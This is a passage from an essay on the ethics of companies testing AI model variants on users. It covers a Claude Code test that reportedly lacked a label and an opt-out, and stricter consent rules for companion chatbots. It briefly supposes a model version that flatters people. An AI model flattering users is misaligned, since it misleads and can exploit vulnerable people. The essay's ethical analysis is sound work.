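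The Claude Code test probably met the first two conditions. By the programmer's account, it failed the third and fourth. A label and a switch would have fixed both failures without much harm to the results. A test of a version that the company expects to flatter people fails the first condition, so the company should study that version with informed volunteers or simulated users.

Companion chatbots need a stricter rule, because their users may be lonely or in distress and may have told the chatbot things they have told nobody else. If a company wants to test whether a more distant or clingier personality keeps these users talking, it should ask them first, even though those who agree won't be typical of all users. If too few agree for a useful test, the company should treat the refusals as evidence against running it.
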